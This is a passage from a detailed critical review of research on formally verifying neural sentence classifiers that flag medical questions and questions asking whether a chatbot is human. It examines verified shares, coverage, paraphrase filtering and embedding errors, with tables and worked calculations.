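| Cubes | 37.96 / 5.00 | 1.14 / 0.00 | 5.77 / 0.00 | 51.70 / 5.28 | 57.45 / 2.83 | 62.57 / 8.68 |
| Polyjuice rewrites | 61.57 / 50.09 | 49.65 / 26.97 | 38.22 / 28.59 | 76.58 / 55.44 | 82.24 / 57.36 | 66.22 / 59.76 |
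| Characters, mixed | 64.03 / 39.71 | 37.05 / 7.59 | 39.00 / 10.31 | 77.59 / 50.12 | 81.94 / 47.11 | 79.32 / 51.60 |
| Character deleted | 64.15 / 39.62 | 35.29 / 5.28 | 38.66 / 8.49 | 77.25 / 49.78 | 81.47 / 46.14 | 78.57 / 50.31 |
| Character inserted | 64.65 / 44.66 | 41.50 / 12.84 | 42.28 / 15.67 | 77.50 / 53.99 | 82.31 / 52.12 | 78.70 / 55.67 |
| Character repeated | 66.83 / 48.71 | 42.47 / 11.05 | 44.22 / 14.90 | 77.98 / 57.76 | 83.48 / 56.14 | 80.21 / 58.52 |
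| Character replaced | 64.75 / 37.49 | 34.89 / 7.92 | 37.29 / 9.18 | 77.92 / 48.02 | 82.47 / 44.59 | 79.40 / 50.10 |
| Characters swapped | 64.36 / 42.60 | 37.94 / 7.40 | 39.03 / 10.58 | 78.67 / 52.07 | 82.72 / 48.27 | 80.76 / 53.65 |
| Test accuracy (%) | 94.49 | 93.46 | 93.19 | 95.09 | 93.49 | 95.04 |

Marabou verified between 62% and 67% of the perturbation regions for medical questions even without robust training, compared with at most 45.87% for the robot questions after adversarial training.

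Adversarial training on Polyjuice regions raised the verified share to between 81% and 83% for every kind of perturbation region but lowered test accuracy by one percentage point. Training on character regions raised the share slightly less but improved test accuracy to 95.09%, so a developer can gain robustness on this task without losing accuracy.

Casadio and colleagues attribute the improvement from Polyjuice training to the strength of the rewrites, and write that this training makes networks easier to verify however the regions are formed. Marabou's results support this for all seven kinds of perturbation region but not for cubes. Polyjuice training also has only a small advantage over training on plain cubes for typing errors. On the mixed character regions, training on cubes achieves about 85% of the improvement from Polyjuice training.

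On the Polyjuice regions, the advantage over the cube-trained network looks large with Marabou (82.24% against 66.22%), but ERAN reverses the order (57.36% against 59.76%). Marabou may have run out of time on many of these regions for the cube-trained network. It proved only about six percentage points more of them than ERAN did, whereas the difference is at least 20 points for every other combination of adversarially trained network and region type. It is therefore unclear how much the rewrites add.

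### Data augmentation lowered the verified share

Data augmentation reduced the share of regions that Marabou proved, to between 35% and 50% for perturbation regions and less than 6% for cubes. Casadio and colleagues' claim that augmentation lowers the verified share therefore holds for medical questions under both verifiers and for every kind of region. For robot questions, it did not hold in all of these cases.

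The result is surprising because all the added sentences were medical, which might be expected to make the network more likely to classify sentences as "medical". The network trained on extra Polyjuice rewrites even has a lower verified share on Polyjuice regions than the one trained on typing errors. Overfitting may explain this. The network with added typing errors classified 99.08% of its training sentences correctly but only 93.46% of the test sentences, the widest gap of the six networks. A network can fit individual points this closely by bending its decision boundary around them, and the bends may cut through the boxes.

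### Why the medical task was easier to verify

Neither test accuracy nor region size can explain why Marabou verified a larger share of the regions for medical questions than for robot questions. The two baseline networks' test accuracies are within one percentage point of each other. The cubes are the same size in both tasks, but Marabou verified 37.96% of them for medical questions and 1.79% for robot questions. The cubes are also about equally large relative to the data, because the boxes that enclose all the training sentences differ in average width by only about 5%. The regions for swapped characters are, on average, twice as large for medical questions, yet Marabou verified 64.36% of them, compared with 8.07% for robot questions.

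The medical questions seem to lie further from the decision boundary. Casadio and colleagues also tried cubes a tenth as wide, which reach only 0.005 from the sentence in each dimension. ERAN verified 97.86% of these for medical questions and 88.67% for robot questions. So the baseline network classifies most robot questions correctly throughout the small cubes, but rarely throughout larger ones. Tests on altered sentences also suggest that robot questions lie closer to the boundary. When typing errors, word changes and Vicuna's paraphrases were added to the test questions, the share that the baseline network caught fell from 93.25% to 89.64% for medical questions and from 91.29% to 71.86% for robot questions.

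Casadio and colleagues compare the datasets mainly when discussing other measurements. They suggest that noisy labels may explain why some robot regions contain sentences of the wrong class, and contrast these labels with the expert's medical labels. For example, "are robot you you a" is labelled negative because it is ungrammatical, although shuffling the words of a real question could produce almost the same string. When interpreting coverage, they also describe the robot questions as many wordings of the same query and the medical questions as diverse in meaning.

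Mislabelled sentences also lower the verified share, because a network cannot leave a wide margin around a question if a near-copy of it has the opposite label. But they are probably a small part of the problem. Correctly labelled negatives such as "are you a doctor?" are just as close to "are you a robot?", whereas a random Reddit post is unlikely to be that close to a question about a mole.

The distance of the negative examples matters because every region in these experiments surrounds a question that the classifier should flag. A network that flagged every input would pass all the proofs and be useless. Only the negative examples keep training from moving towards that extreme, and if they are far away, the network can greatly extend the flagged area before it misclassifies any of them. Adversarial training on regions that combine all the changes had this effect, raising the share of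 medical test questions caught to 97.36%, while the share of flagged questions that were not medical rose only from about 5% to 7%. For robot questions, the share of flagged questions that were false alarms rose from about 4% to 15%.

The class definitions probably contribute too, because the medical class is defined by topic and the robot class by intention. A question about antibiotics keeps its topic through most typing errors and rewrites, but changing a single word can remove the intention to ask whether one is talking to a machine. For example, "do you like robots?" is still about robots but doesn't ask that. Encoders may well represent a sentence's topic more reliably than the speaker's purpose, although these experiments do not test that. Merging the grades also helps, because it removes the one boundary that BERT could not find.

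Variety among the medical questions does little harm unless a region has to enclose several of them. When Casadio and colleagues divided the questions into 250 clusters of about four each, ERAN proved only 4.08% of the regions for the baseline network and at most 6% after adversarial training. The high verified shares therefore apply to variants of individual questions, as in the robot task.

A fairly simple experiment could test how much the negative examples matter. A researcher could train a network on the robot dataset with only its 680 random sentences as negatives, and see whether the verified share rises towards the medical level. The researcher could also make the medical dataset harder by adding questions about sick pets, hospital bills or illnesses in novels as negatives. If the verified share then fell sharply, the present figures would mostly reflect the choice of negatives.

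### A filter for serious and critical questions only

Casadio and colleagues suggest collecting a new dataset of only serious and critical questions and building verified filters around them, to stop a chatbot from giving medical advice in the most dangerous cases. This would focus verification on the questions where a mistake would do the most harm. It would also make the verified share more informative, since trivial questions could no longer raise it.

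The difficulty depends on what the classifier has to distinguish. A developer could keep the present division between medical and non-medical questions and draw regions only around the high-risk questions. The proofs should then be about as easy as they are now, and they would guarantee that the classifier flags certain emergencies. But the classifier would still flag the hot-dog question.

A filter that lets harmless medical questions through needs a classifier that separates them from serious ones. The harmless questions then become negative examples, and many of them lie close to the positive ones, as in the robot task. The verified share would probably drop, and the existing data offer too few examples to learn from. Abercrombie and Rieser suggest generating synthetic examples, but a rewriting tool can easily change how serious a question is. Casadio and colleagues acknowledge that details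 invented in a paraphrase would be a bigger problem if the labels distinguished levels of risk. For example, if a rewrite drops the chest pain from a question, the result may still be medical, but it no longer belongs in a region for emergencies.

Such a filter would also inherit any gaps in the grading scheme. The World Economic Forum lists information about drug interactions among its examples of low risk. A person who asks about mixing Xanax with alcohol may feel well at the time, so a grader who looks only at their present condition could mark the question as non-serious, and the filter would let it through.

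## How many new phrasings the proved regions cover

A proof over a region is useful to a developer only if users' questions fall inside that region. Casadio and colleagues therefore measured coverage as well as the verified share in two experiments, one with regions of very different sizes and one with regions that combine typing errors, word changes and paraphrases.

### From tiny cubes to one large box

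To compare region sizes, Casadio and colleagues used a program to generate new phrasings of the robot and medical training questions. They used the same kinds of typing errors and word changes as before, plus Polyjuice for the medical questions. This gave 144,500 altered robot questions and 11,209 altered medical questions. These totals don't match the procedure they describe, which makes four versions of each question for each kind of change. That would give 44 per robot question and 48 per medical question, but the totals work out to 50 and about 11.

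The smallest regions were cubes with ε = 0.005, which are 0.01 wide in each dimension. The cubes in the earlier experiments had ε = 0.05 and were ten times as wide. In 30 dimensions, this makes an enormous difference to the volume, which is the product of 30 widths:

$$(2 \times 0.05)^{30} = 0.1^{30} = 10^{-30} \qquad\qquad (2 \times 0.005)^{30} = 0.01^{30} = 10^{-60}$$

For the largest region, the researchers drew a single box around all the training questions of the class, then shrank it until it contained no training sentence from the other class. The box for robot questions has a volume of $7.55 \times 10^{-11}$. A cube of that volume would be about 0.46 wide, which is roughly 46 times the width of the smallest cubes, and would have nearly $10^{50}$ times the volume of each.

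The table compares these extremes with the regions from the earlier experiments. Each cell gives the figure for robot questions, then medical questions. The width is the side length of a cube with the regions' average volume. The verified shares are for networks adversarially trained on the same regions. ERAN checked the smallest cubes and the large box, and Marabou checked the rest.

| Regions (robot / medical) | Width per dimension | Verified share (%) | Coverage (%) |
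|---|---|---|---|
| Cubes, ε = 0.005 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 98.22 / 99.60 | 1.95 / 0.09 |
| Cubes, ε = 0.05 | 0.10 / 0.10 | 18.46 / 62.57 | 38.47 / 28.49 |
| Word changes / Polyjuice rewrites | 0.10 / 0.12 | 45.12 / 82.24 | 47.67 / 28.74 |
| One large box | 0.46 / 0.52 | 0 / 0 | 50.91 / 37.13 |

The smallest cubes have nearly perfect verified shares but contain very few of the altered questions. Casadio and colleagues call proofs over such cubes "mathematically sound but pragmatically useless". The cubes held 2,821 of the 144,500 altered robot questions, or about one per cube, and 10 of the 11,209 altered medical questions, or about one per hundred cubes. Some of these may not be new sentences, since an alteration such as swapping the two t's in "chatting" leaves the sentence unchanged.

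The large box covered more altered questions than any other kind of region, but ERAN could not prove it for any network, even one trained on the box itself. Each network likely makes a mistake somewhere in the box, because close variants of the unwanted sentences may remain inside after the shrinking, but ERAN's failure doesn't prove this.

A box drawn around every training question contains only half of their altered versions, probably because the box is then shrunk. Moving a wall to exclude an unwanted sentence can also exclude wanted ones.

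Casadio and colleagues call this pattern a trade-off between "verifiability" (the verified share) and "generalisability" (coverage). With cubes, a developer can improve one only by giving up some of the other. They propose changing the shape of the regions as well as the size.

### How much the shape of a region helps

For robot questions, regions built from word changes cover 47.67% of the altered questions, compared with 38.47% for cubes of about the same volume. Marabou also proved more than twice as many of the word-change regions as cubes. Casadio and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to a suitable size and partly to a more precise shape.

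The medical results support this only for the verified share. The Polyjuice regions covered 3,222 altered questions and the cubes covered 3,194, a difference of 28 in a test of more than 11,000 sentences. Although the Polyjuice regions have about 200 times the average volume of the cubes, their shape and extra volume added little coverage.

Average volume is also a poor guide to the size of a typical region. A region twice as wide as another in each of the 30 dimensions has $2^{30}$ (about a billion) times the volume, so a few unusually wide regions can determine the average. Two sets of regions with the same average volume may therefore have very different typical widths.

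The coverage comparison for robot questions may also favour the word regions, because the same program made both the test sentences and the sentences that define the regions. Three of the six word changes (negation, verb tense, and singular or plural verbs) have few possible results. For example, whenever the program changes the tense of "are" in "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?", it produces "Can u tell me if you were a chatbot?" A second run will therefore often repeat a sentence that helped to define the region, and that sentence must lie inside it. According to the published description, these three changes account for 12 of the 44 altered versions of each question.

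The cubes use no perturbations, so repeated sentences do not inflate their 38.47%. That makes it the cleaner measure of how far a region extends to new strings. Some of the word regions' nine-point lead may come from repeated sentences, but Casadio and colleagues do not report how many test sentences were repeats.

They find the 47.67% encouraging because the word regions together fill only about $6 \times 10^{-23}$ percent of the box that encloses the whole training set. That fraction is less remarkable than it looks, because in 30 dimensions a box half as wide as another in every direction fills only a billionth of it, and sentences are not spread evenly through the space. The cubes with ε = 0.05 fill about $5 \times 10^{-23}$ percent of the enclosing box and still cover 38.47% of the altered questions.

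### Most of the regions in the 47.67% had no proof

The 47.67% is the coverage of all the word regions, proved or not, because coverage is defined using only sentences and regions. Casadio and colleagues write that "the existence of a verified network N will be assumed", but in their experiments Marabou proved only 11.69% of the word regions for the baseline network and 45.12% after adversarial training.

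Multiplying coverage by the verified share gives a rough estimate of the share of test sentences that fall inside proved regions. For the word regions, the estimate is 5.6% with the baseline network and 21.5% after adversarial training. It assumes that proved regions hold as many test sentences as unproved ones. If the proved regions are mostly the smaller ones, the true figure is lower. Overlap between regions could make it higher, since a sentence needs only one proved region around it.

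The same calculation gives 7.1% for the wider cubes and 1.9% for the smallest ones. For medical questions, it gives 23.6% for Polyjuice regions, 17.8% for the wider cubes and less than 0.1% for the smallest. This supports the researchers' advice to build regions from perturbations, and the calculation increases the advantage of doing so for robot questions. But the guarantees cover at most about a quarter of the altered questions, even though the test uses the same kinds of change that define the regions.

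Casadio and colleagues also write that stronger perturbations in adversarial training raise the verified share "at no cost to generalisability". Training could not have reduced generalisability under this measure of coverage. It changes the network but not the regions, so the number of sentences inside them stays the same.

### Regions that combine typing errors, word changes and paraphrases

In their later experiment, Casadio and colleagues combined all the kinds of change in each region. For each question, the program produced five versions with typing errors and six with word changes, and the chatbot Vicuna produced up to five paraphrases, such as "Will I be contagious for long?" for "How long will I be contagious?". Each region therefore encloses an original question and up to 16 altered versions.

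The researchers also compared three encoders. The smallest is the 22-million-parameter version of Sentence-BERT used in the other experiments. The other two are based on GPT models and have 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. The researchers checked all the regions with Marabou, and this time they counted only sentences inside proved regions toward coverage.

| Encoder and network | Robot: verified share (%) | Robot: coverage (%) | Medical: verified share (%) | Medical: coverage (%) |
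|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 million, baseline | 2.56 | 2.85 | 58.71 | 58.82 |
| 22 million, adversarial | 15.92 | 19.00 | 70.61 | 70.05 |
| 22 million, adversarial, filtered regions | 21.89 | 21.65 | 73.47 | 70.60 |
| 1.3 billion, baseline | 0.34 | 0.29 | 11.02 | 13.47 |
| 1.3 billion, adversarial | 11.27 | 12.80 | 20.19 | 20.17 |
| 2.7 billion, baseline | 0.35 | 0.42 | 13.44 | 16.03 |
| 2.7 billion, adversarial | 11.63 | 13.52 | 24.92 | 25.48 |

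The best results, in the third row, come from regions that the researchers redrew after discarding altered sentences whose embeddings differed too much from the original's. Compared with a baseline that also used filtered regions, adversarial training raised the verified share from 2.56% to 21.89% for robot questions and from 58.71% to 73.47% for medical ones.

Combining the changes made the regions harder to prove. With the small encoder and adversarial training, Marabou proved 45.12% of the robot-question regions built from word changes alone, but only 15.92% of the unfiltered combined regions. For medical questions, the share fell from 82.24% for Polyjuice regions to 70.61% for combined regions. A region that encloses paraphrases as well as typing errors is larger, and the network must classify every point in it correctly. The drop was much larger for the robot questions, which lie closer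 to the negative examples.

### Why larger encoders gave fewer proofs

Verification was harder with larger encoders, even though they should represent meaning better. Larger encoders reduced the share verified after adversarial training from about 70% to between 20% and 25% for medical questions, and from about 16% to between 11% and 12% for robot questions.

Casadio and colleagues attribute this to volume, since larger regions are harder to prove. The regions from the two larger encoders have between $10^{52}$ and $10^{55}$ times the volume of those from the small one. If the larger regions also have 30 dimensions, they are about 54 to 68 times as wide in each dimension.

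However, volumes from different encoders are not directly comparable, because each encoder has its own scale. Suppose an encoder multiplied every number in its embeddings by 60. Every region would become 60 times as wide, and robot questions would be 60 times as far from unrelated sentences. A network with first-layer weights 60 times smaller would give the same answers as before, and the same regions would be provable. But in 30 dimensions, their volume would have grown by a factor of about $10^{53}$, which is within the range that Casadio and colleagues report. A difference in scale alone could therefore account for the whole difference in volume.

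What matters is a region's width relative to the distance between the classes. Casadio and colleagues don't report this ratio for the larger encoders, but there is some indirect evidence that the regions are wide by this measure too. When they trained networks on these regions to detect robot questions, around 40% of the test sentences that the networks flagged were false alarms, compared with 15% for the small encoder. The training seems to have expanded the flagged area to include unrelated sentences. The volume explanation may well be right, but testing it would require dividing each region's width by the spread of the data.

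They also associate greater volume with greater coverage, but the table does not show this. For medical questions, the adversarially trained networks had 15.6 covered sentences per proved region with the small encoder, 15.7 with the middle one and 16.1 with the largest. If the enormous regions contained many more phrasings, these numbers should differ far more.

### The coverage test appears to reuse the sentences that define the regions

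The program and Vicuna produced an average of 15.7 altered versions of each medical question. This is almost exactly the number of covered sentences per proved region, so the coverage test may be counting the same sentences that the researchers used to draw the regions.

The totals point the same way. The test contains 44,013 altered robot questions and 15,530 altered medical questions. In a different part of the article, Casadio and colleagues list how many perturbations of each kind they generated, before filtering:

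| | Typing errors | Vicuna paraphrases | Word changes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot questions | 14,450 | 12,223 | 17,340 | 44,013 |
| Medical questions | 4,945 | 4,651 | 5,934 | 15,530 |

Both sums exactly match the size of the test. A new set of typing errors and word changes could have the same size, since the program makes a fixed number per question. But Vicuna returned fewer than five usable paraphrases for many questions, so a second round is unlikely to have produced exactly 12,223 and 4,651 again.

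This is an inference from the definitions and tables, since Casadio and colleagues do not say outright that they reused the sentences. They do use the same symbol for the set of perturbations that defines the regions and the set used in the test. Their benchmark repository, *safeNLP*, does not settle the question because it lists the data, the trained networks and a script that writes verification problems, but no script that measures coverage.

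If the reading is correct, the coverage figures largely repeat the verified shares, because every sentence that helped to define a box lies inside it. Let $n_i$ be the number of altered sentences that define region i, and let P be the set of proved regions. Without filtering, this gives

$$\text{coverage} \;\ge\; \frac{\sum_{i \in P} n_i}{\sum_{i} n_i}$$

If every region had the same number of altered sentences, the right-hand side would equal the verified share. Most regions have about 16, so the two should be close. Filtering removes some sentences from the regions but not from the test, so the predicted coverage is then the verified share times the proportion of sentences the filter keeps, which is 86.5% for robot questions and 96.2% for medical ones. The next table compares the predicted coverage with the coverage Casadio and colleagues report for the small encoder after adversarial training.

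| Regions | Verified share (%) | Predicted coverage (%) | Reported coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, unfiltered | 15.92 | 15.9 | 19.00 |
| Robot, filtered | 21.89 | 18.9 | 21.65 |
| Medical, unfiltered | 70.61 | 70.6 | 70.05 |
| Medical, filtered | 73.47 | 70.7 | 70.60 |

For medical questions, the prediction is within one percentage point both times. The 70.6% coverage therefore adds almost nothing to the verified share, and very few of the covered sentences can come from outside a region's own list.

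For robot questions, the reported coverage is about three points higher than predicted, and some of the difference may be real coverage of other phrasings. Marabou proved 15.92% of the unfiltered regions, which is about 460 regions if there were 2,890 in total, as the other totals imply. Each region has at most 16 altered sentences of its own, so these make up at most about 7,360 of the 8,361 covered sentences. At least about 1,000 must then be variants of one question that fell in the proved region of another, which is plausible for a dataset with many near-copies of the same question. The proofs therefore cover a few phrasings beyond the sentences behind each region, but 1,000 sentences are only about 2% of the test.

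Filtering made the regions smaller, yet coverage rose. Their earlier results had led Casadio and colleagues to expect the opposite, and they conjecture that the gain in precision outweighed the loss in volume. A simpler explanation, based on the same reading, is that Marabou could prove more of the smaller regions, and each newly proved region added its sentences to the count.

### Why reuse makes such a difference

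Unlike the sentences that define a box, a new sentence of the same kind may well lie outside it, and in 30 dimensions the chance of this is high. Suppose a box encloses n points and a new point comes from the same source. In any one dimension, the new value is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 values. It falls outside the box if it is the smallest or the largest, so the chance that it falls inside is

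$$\frac{n-1}{n+1}$$

With 17 points, an original question and 16 altered versions, the chance that a new phrasing falls inside the region in any one dimension is 16/18, or about 89%. If the 30 dimensions varied independently, the chance of falling inside in all 30 would be $(16/18)^{30}$, or about 3%. For a word region with seven points, it would be $(6/8)^{30}$, or about 0.02%.

Actual coverage should be higher than calculated, because many typing errors barely move a sentence, and a sentence that moves little in one dimension probably moves little in the others. The cubes in the size comparison covered 38.47% of altered robot questions, though none of those questions were used to build them. Still, the calculation shows that a box can contain all 16 of the altered sentences used to build it and miss most of the next 16.

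A tighter shape could widen the gap in coverage between old and new sentences. Casadio and colleagues also tried zonotopes, shapes made by adding together line segments in different directions, which can follow slanted data more closely than a box. On the medical Polyjuice regions, the verifier CORA proved 55.73% of the zonotopes and 29.10% of the boxes. They don't report coverage for the zonotopes. If a zonotope encloses the same sentences as the box but less of the space around them, it could contain fewer new phrasings, and a test on the enclosed sentences would not show the loss.

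Neither experiment measures how many new sentences fall inside proved regions. The size comparison used newly generated sentences but counted unproved regions, while the Vicuna experiment counted only proved regions but apparently reused old sentences. The 47.67% and 21.65% figures for robot questions are therefore not comparable, so the lower figure does not show that combining the changes reduced coverage.

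### What independently written questions would add

The robot-question class contains many wordings of the same query, which is a reason to want coverage above 21.65%. Casadio and colleagues cite the same variety to argue that 21.65% still gives "a robust filter". But a user typically asks whether they are talking to a machine in one wording, and a proof about another wording doesn't help if the question lands outside every proved region. The network may still classify the question correctly, as it does most test questions, but the developer then has only ordinary test accuracy to rely on.

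The paper acknowledges that many unseen medical questions lie outside both the dataset and the proved regions. The 70.6% refers to altered versions of 989 Reddit questions, so the test does not cover questions about illnesses absent from those 989.

The most direct way to measure coverage is to count how many independently written questions fall inside the proved regions. The journal article doesn't report this count, although both datasets include test questions that were not used to draw the regions. Casadio and colleagues used these questions to measure the networks' accuracy.

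The closest existing result is the single box from their 2022 study, which, before it was rotated, contained 74.26% of the "are you a robot?" test questions. Those questions had not been used to build the box, but they came from the same grammar as the training questions, and the verifier could not prove that the classifier was correct throughout the box.

The 370 sentences that Gros and colleagues collected from new workers would be a harder test, because the grammar recognised fewer than half of the positive ones. Proved regions around a few hundred of the grammar's questions could recognise more than the grammar did only if the encoder placed very differently worded questions close together. The encoder is trained to do this, so higher coverage is possible, but few variants landed in another question's region, which suggests that coverage would be low.

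A program can check whether a sentence lies in a region in a tiny fraction of a second, by comparing the sentence's 30 numbers with the region's boundaries. About 300 positive questions would be enough to estimate coverage to within roughly six percentage points. A researcher could first repeat the existing experiment with newly generated typing errors and paraphrases, then test the held-out questions, and finally test questions from real users. The drop in coverage from each stage to the next would show whether the regions fail on new typing errors, on new questions from the same source, or only on the way other people write.

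The result would also help a developer choose between verifying the regions and simply running the classifier on all 44,013 altered questions.

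## Sentences of the wrong class inside proved regions

A proof shows that the classifier gives the same output throughout a region, whatever the sentences inside it mean. Casadio and colleagues call it "seemingly paradoxical" that a verifier can prove a region and a person can then find a sentence inside it that the classifier gets wrong.

Casadio and colleagues illustrate this with "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?", which Vicuna rewrote as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" The new sentence asks about the listener's tastes and no longer asks whether the listener is human. If it falls inside a proved region, the proof guarantees that the classifier will still flag it as a robot question.

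### Two assumptions that can fail

The method assumes that the encoder places sentences of similar meaning close together and other sentences far away. If the encoder places an unrelated sentence among the phrasings of "are you a robot?", the box around those phrasings may also contain that sentence.

The method also assumes that altering a sentence leaves its class unchanged. When an alteration does change the class, the researchers still draw the box to include the altered sentence, because they believe it belongs there. A better encoder would not help and might make the box worse, because it would place the altered sentence far from the original and the box would have to stretch to include it.

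The harm from a wrong-class sentence depends on which class the region is certified for. All the regions in these studies surround questions that a chatbot should handle with care, so a wrong-class sentence inside one causes a false alarm. If a developer instead certified regions of harmless messages and let through everything inside them, a dangerous message in such a region would count as verifiably safe. Casadio and colleagues warn about this case and verify only the class they want to catch.

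### What Vicuna did to medical questions

Vicuna often rewrote medical questions too literally. For "Where did my period go??" it wrote "I seem to have misplaced my period." It rewrote "Hair loss!" as "Baldness is upon thee!" and four more lines in the same mock-Shakespearean style. One of its versions of a question about dying in one's sleep is about the chance of "kicking the bucket while snoozing".

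Some rewrites also added content. One user asked why they get a bad headache when they don't eat enough during the day, and several rewrites state that low blood sugar is the cause, which the user never said. Most of these sentences are still about health, so they arguably stay in the merged medical class. A paraphrase of a robot question can change less before it leaves its class, because the class depends on what the speaker wants to know.

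### What two annotators found

Casadio and colleagues checked the second assumption by hand. For each dataset, they took ten altered sentences for each kind of typing error and word change, plus 50 Vicuna paraphrases. This gave 160 pairs of original and altered sentences for robot questions and 130 for medical ones. Two annotators rated all the pairs on similarity of meaning (1 to 4), grammar (1 to 3), and whether the label was still correct. The table shows the percentage of label ratings that were correct, incorrect and unsure.

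| Altered sentences | Pairs | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot: typing errors and word changes | 110 | 88.2 / 0.9 / 10.9 | 85.5 / 4.5 / 10.0 |
| Robot: Vicuna paraphrases | 50 | 78 / 20 / 2 | 70 / 24 / 6 |
| Medical: typing errors and word changes | 80 | 90 / 0 / 10 | 97.5 / 0 / 2.5 |
| Medical: Vicuna paraphrases | 50 | 88 / 4 / 8 | 74 / 0 / 26 |

The simple alterations rarely changed a sentence's class. Vicuna's paraphrases of robot questions changed it much more often; one annotator judged 10 of 50 labels incorrect, and the other judged 12 incorrect. These paraphrases were also almost perfectly grammatical, so checking fluency would not reveal which ones had changed meaning.

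The annotators agreed poorly on labels, with an intraclass correlation of 0.29, where 1 would mean identical ratings. The correlation was 0.43 for grammar and higher for meaning, where Casadio and colleagues call the agreement moderate. They attribute the grammar figure to a misunderstanding, because only one annotator counted spelling mistakes as bad grammar. They attribute the label figure partly to the ambiguity of the robot dataset.

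The 0.29 is also hard to interpret because the measure is suited to ratings on a scale. The annotators entered 1 for a correct label, 2 for an incorrect one and 3 for unsure, so the calculation treats "correct" and "unsure" as further apart than "correct" and "incorrect". A count of the pairs on which both annotators rejected the label would be more informative, but the article doesn't give one. Between 12 and 22 of the 50 robot paraphrases were rejected by at least one annotator, depending on how much their rejections overlapped. With only 50 sentences, each annotator's percentage has a margin of error of about 11 or 12 points.

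### Whether the program negated medical questions

The article is inconsistent about which word changes Casadio and colleagues applied to medical questions. In the main text, they say they did not use negation or changes of tense or number, and the human check accordingly covers only deleted, repeated and reordered words. But a footnote about the coverage test lists negation and changes of tense and number among those used for medical questions.

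The totals don't show which kinds of change the program applied to medical questions. The later experiment has 5,934 word-level variants of 989 medical questions, exactly six per question. The program could have applied all six kinds of change once each, as it did for robot questions, or the three permitted kinds twice each.

Fortunately, little depends on the answer while all medical questions share one class, because a sentence that denies a symptom is still about health.

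### Filtering by cosine similarity

Since people can't read every altered sentence in a large dataset, Casadio and colleagues looked for an automatic check. They chose cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two embeddings $v_1$ and $v_2$:

$$\cos(v_1, v_2) = \frac{v_1 \cdot v_2}{\lVert v_1 \rVert\, \lVert v_2 \rVert}$$

The value is 1 if the embeddings point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The filter keeps an altered sentence only if its similarity to the original is above 0.6. With the small encoder, it kept the following percentages:

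| | Typing errors | Word changes | Vicuna paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot questions | 87.8 | 99.2 | 67.0 |
| Medical questions | 96.1 | 99.6 | 92.1 |

The researchers then redrew the regions around the remaining sentences. Filtering shrank the robot regions by a factor of about 750,000, according to the volumes in the first version of Casadio and colleagues' preprint. In 30 dimensions, a box loses that much volume if it becomes about 36% narrower in each direction. The smaller size is probably why Marabou could prove more of the regions.

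The filter may not remove the right sentences. Annotators placed about a quarter of the robot paraphrases in the lower half of the meaning-similarity scale, and the filter removed a third. For medical paraphrases, they placed 26% and 30% in the lower half, but the filter removed only 8%. If the sample is typical, at least two thirds of the medical paraphrases that annotators considered different in meaning stayed in the regions.

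The filter also discards sentences that belong in the regions. About 30% of the robot variants it removed contained typing errors, which seldom change a question's meaning. Removing these variants makes the regions tighter and easier to prove, but a developer who wants to cover misspelled questions loses some of the variants the regions were supposed to enclose.

These mistakes are hard to avoid because the filter uses the encoder to measure similarity in meaning. It removes a stray paraphrase if the encoder places it far from the original, but keeps it if the encoder wrongly places it nearby. So the filter can correct failures of the second assumption only where the first one holds. The number of paraphrases kept also depends on the choice of encoder, and the two larger encoders would keep 79% and 82% of the same robot paraphrases. Casadio and colleagues acknowledge the dependence on the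 encoder and the poor match with human ratings, but still recommend the filter as a preprocessing step.

One of their counts looks like a mistake. The filter kept about 99% of the word changes for positive robot questions and for both medical classes, but only 12.5% for negative robot sentences. Deleting or repeating one word should not affect the classes so differently. All three encoders also gave nearly the same figure for this set, although they disagree by up to 15 points elsewhere. The set is 31 sentences short of the expected 17,340, so the lists of altered and original sentences may have become misaligned, and the program may have compared unrelated pairs. This would not affect the embedding error results below, which use unfiltered negative sentences.

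### Word overlap before and after filtering

Casadio and colleagues also used ROUGE, a standard score, to measure how many words Vicuna's paraphrases share with the originals. ROUGE precision is the share of words in the paraphrase that also occur in the original, and ROUGE recall is the share of words in the original that also occur in the paraphrase. ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-3 count sequences of two and three words in the same way. A good paraphrase may score low because it can use entirely different words.

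For medical questions, filtering raised single-word recall from 0.230 to 0.553 and lowered two-word precision from 0.529 to 0.242. Casadio and colleagues infer that the filter removes paraphrases shorter than the original, and perhaps also those that copy a long stretch of it and then add invented content.

However, the figures before and after filtering can't be averages over the same paraphrases. The filter kept 92% of the medical ones. If their average recall was 0.553, the full set's average must have been at least 0.92 × 0.553, or about 0.51, even if every discarded paraphrase scored zero. The reported value is less than half that. The same problem affects two-word precision, which could have been at most about 0.30 before filtering. The researchers presumably calculated the two sets of scores differently, so the change between them isn't reliable evidence of which sentences the filter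 removed.

### How many wrong-class sentences the researchers found

The most direct test of both assumptions is to look for wrong-class sentences in the regions. Casadio and colleagues altered the negative sentences in the same three ways as the positive ones, which gave 40,270 test sentences for the robot task and 12,709 for the medical task. They then counted the regions that contained at least one of these sentences.

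For robot questions, the highest embedding error was 3 regions out of 3,400, or 0.09%. For medical questions, it was zero with every encoder and network. Casadio and colleagues reported the same counts in the first version of the preprint but called the measure "falsifiability". "Embedding error" is less likely to mislead, because a wrong-class sentence refutes the assumption about what the region contains but does not invalidate the proof.

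The wrong-class sentences found inside proved regions included "You a chump" and "You a liar", altered versions of "Are you a chump?" and "Are you a liar". The program probably made them by deleting the first word. The same deletion turns "Are you a chatbot?" into "You a chatbot", so a region that includes "You a chatbot" may well include the other two.

Their third example is harder to interpret. In the original sentence, the speaker supposes that a computer can feel emotions and asks, "does that make you a computer or an actual human?" The altered version is only "does that make it a machine or a person", a philosophical question about computers in general. Casadio and colleagues list the original as negative, although it seems to be a question about the chatbot's identity. They also report that both annotators in the human check thought the pair had similar meanings but the label had changed.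 If the original is negative and the label changed, the altered version is positive and belongs in the region. If the original is positive, the pair should not have been in this test.

### The error rate among proved regions

As defined, embedding error depends only on the regions and the test sentences, but in the published results it also depends on the network. The first and third rows below use the same filtered regions and test sentences, yet the count is one region for the baseline network and three for the adversarially trained network. Casadio and colleagues must therefore have counted only proved regions, while still dividing by all 3,400.

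The next table instead divides by the number of proved regions, which is estimated from the verified shares. It leaves out the baseline networks for the two larger encoders, which had about 12 proved regions each and no errors.

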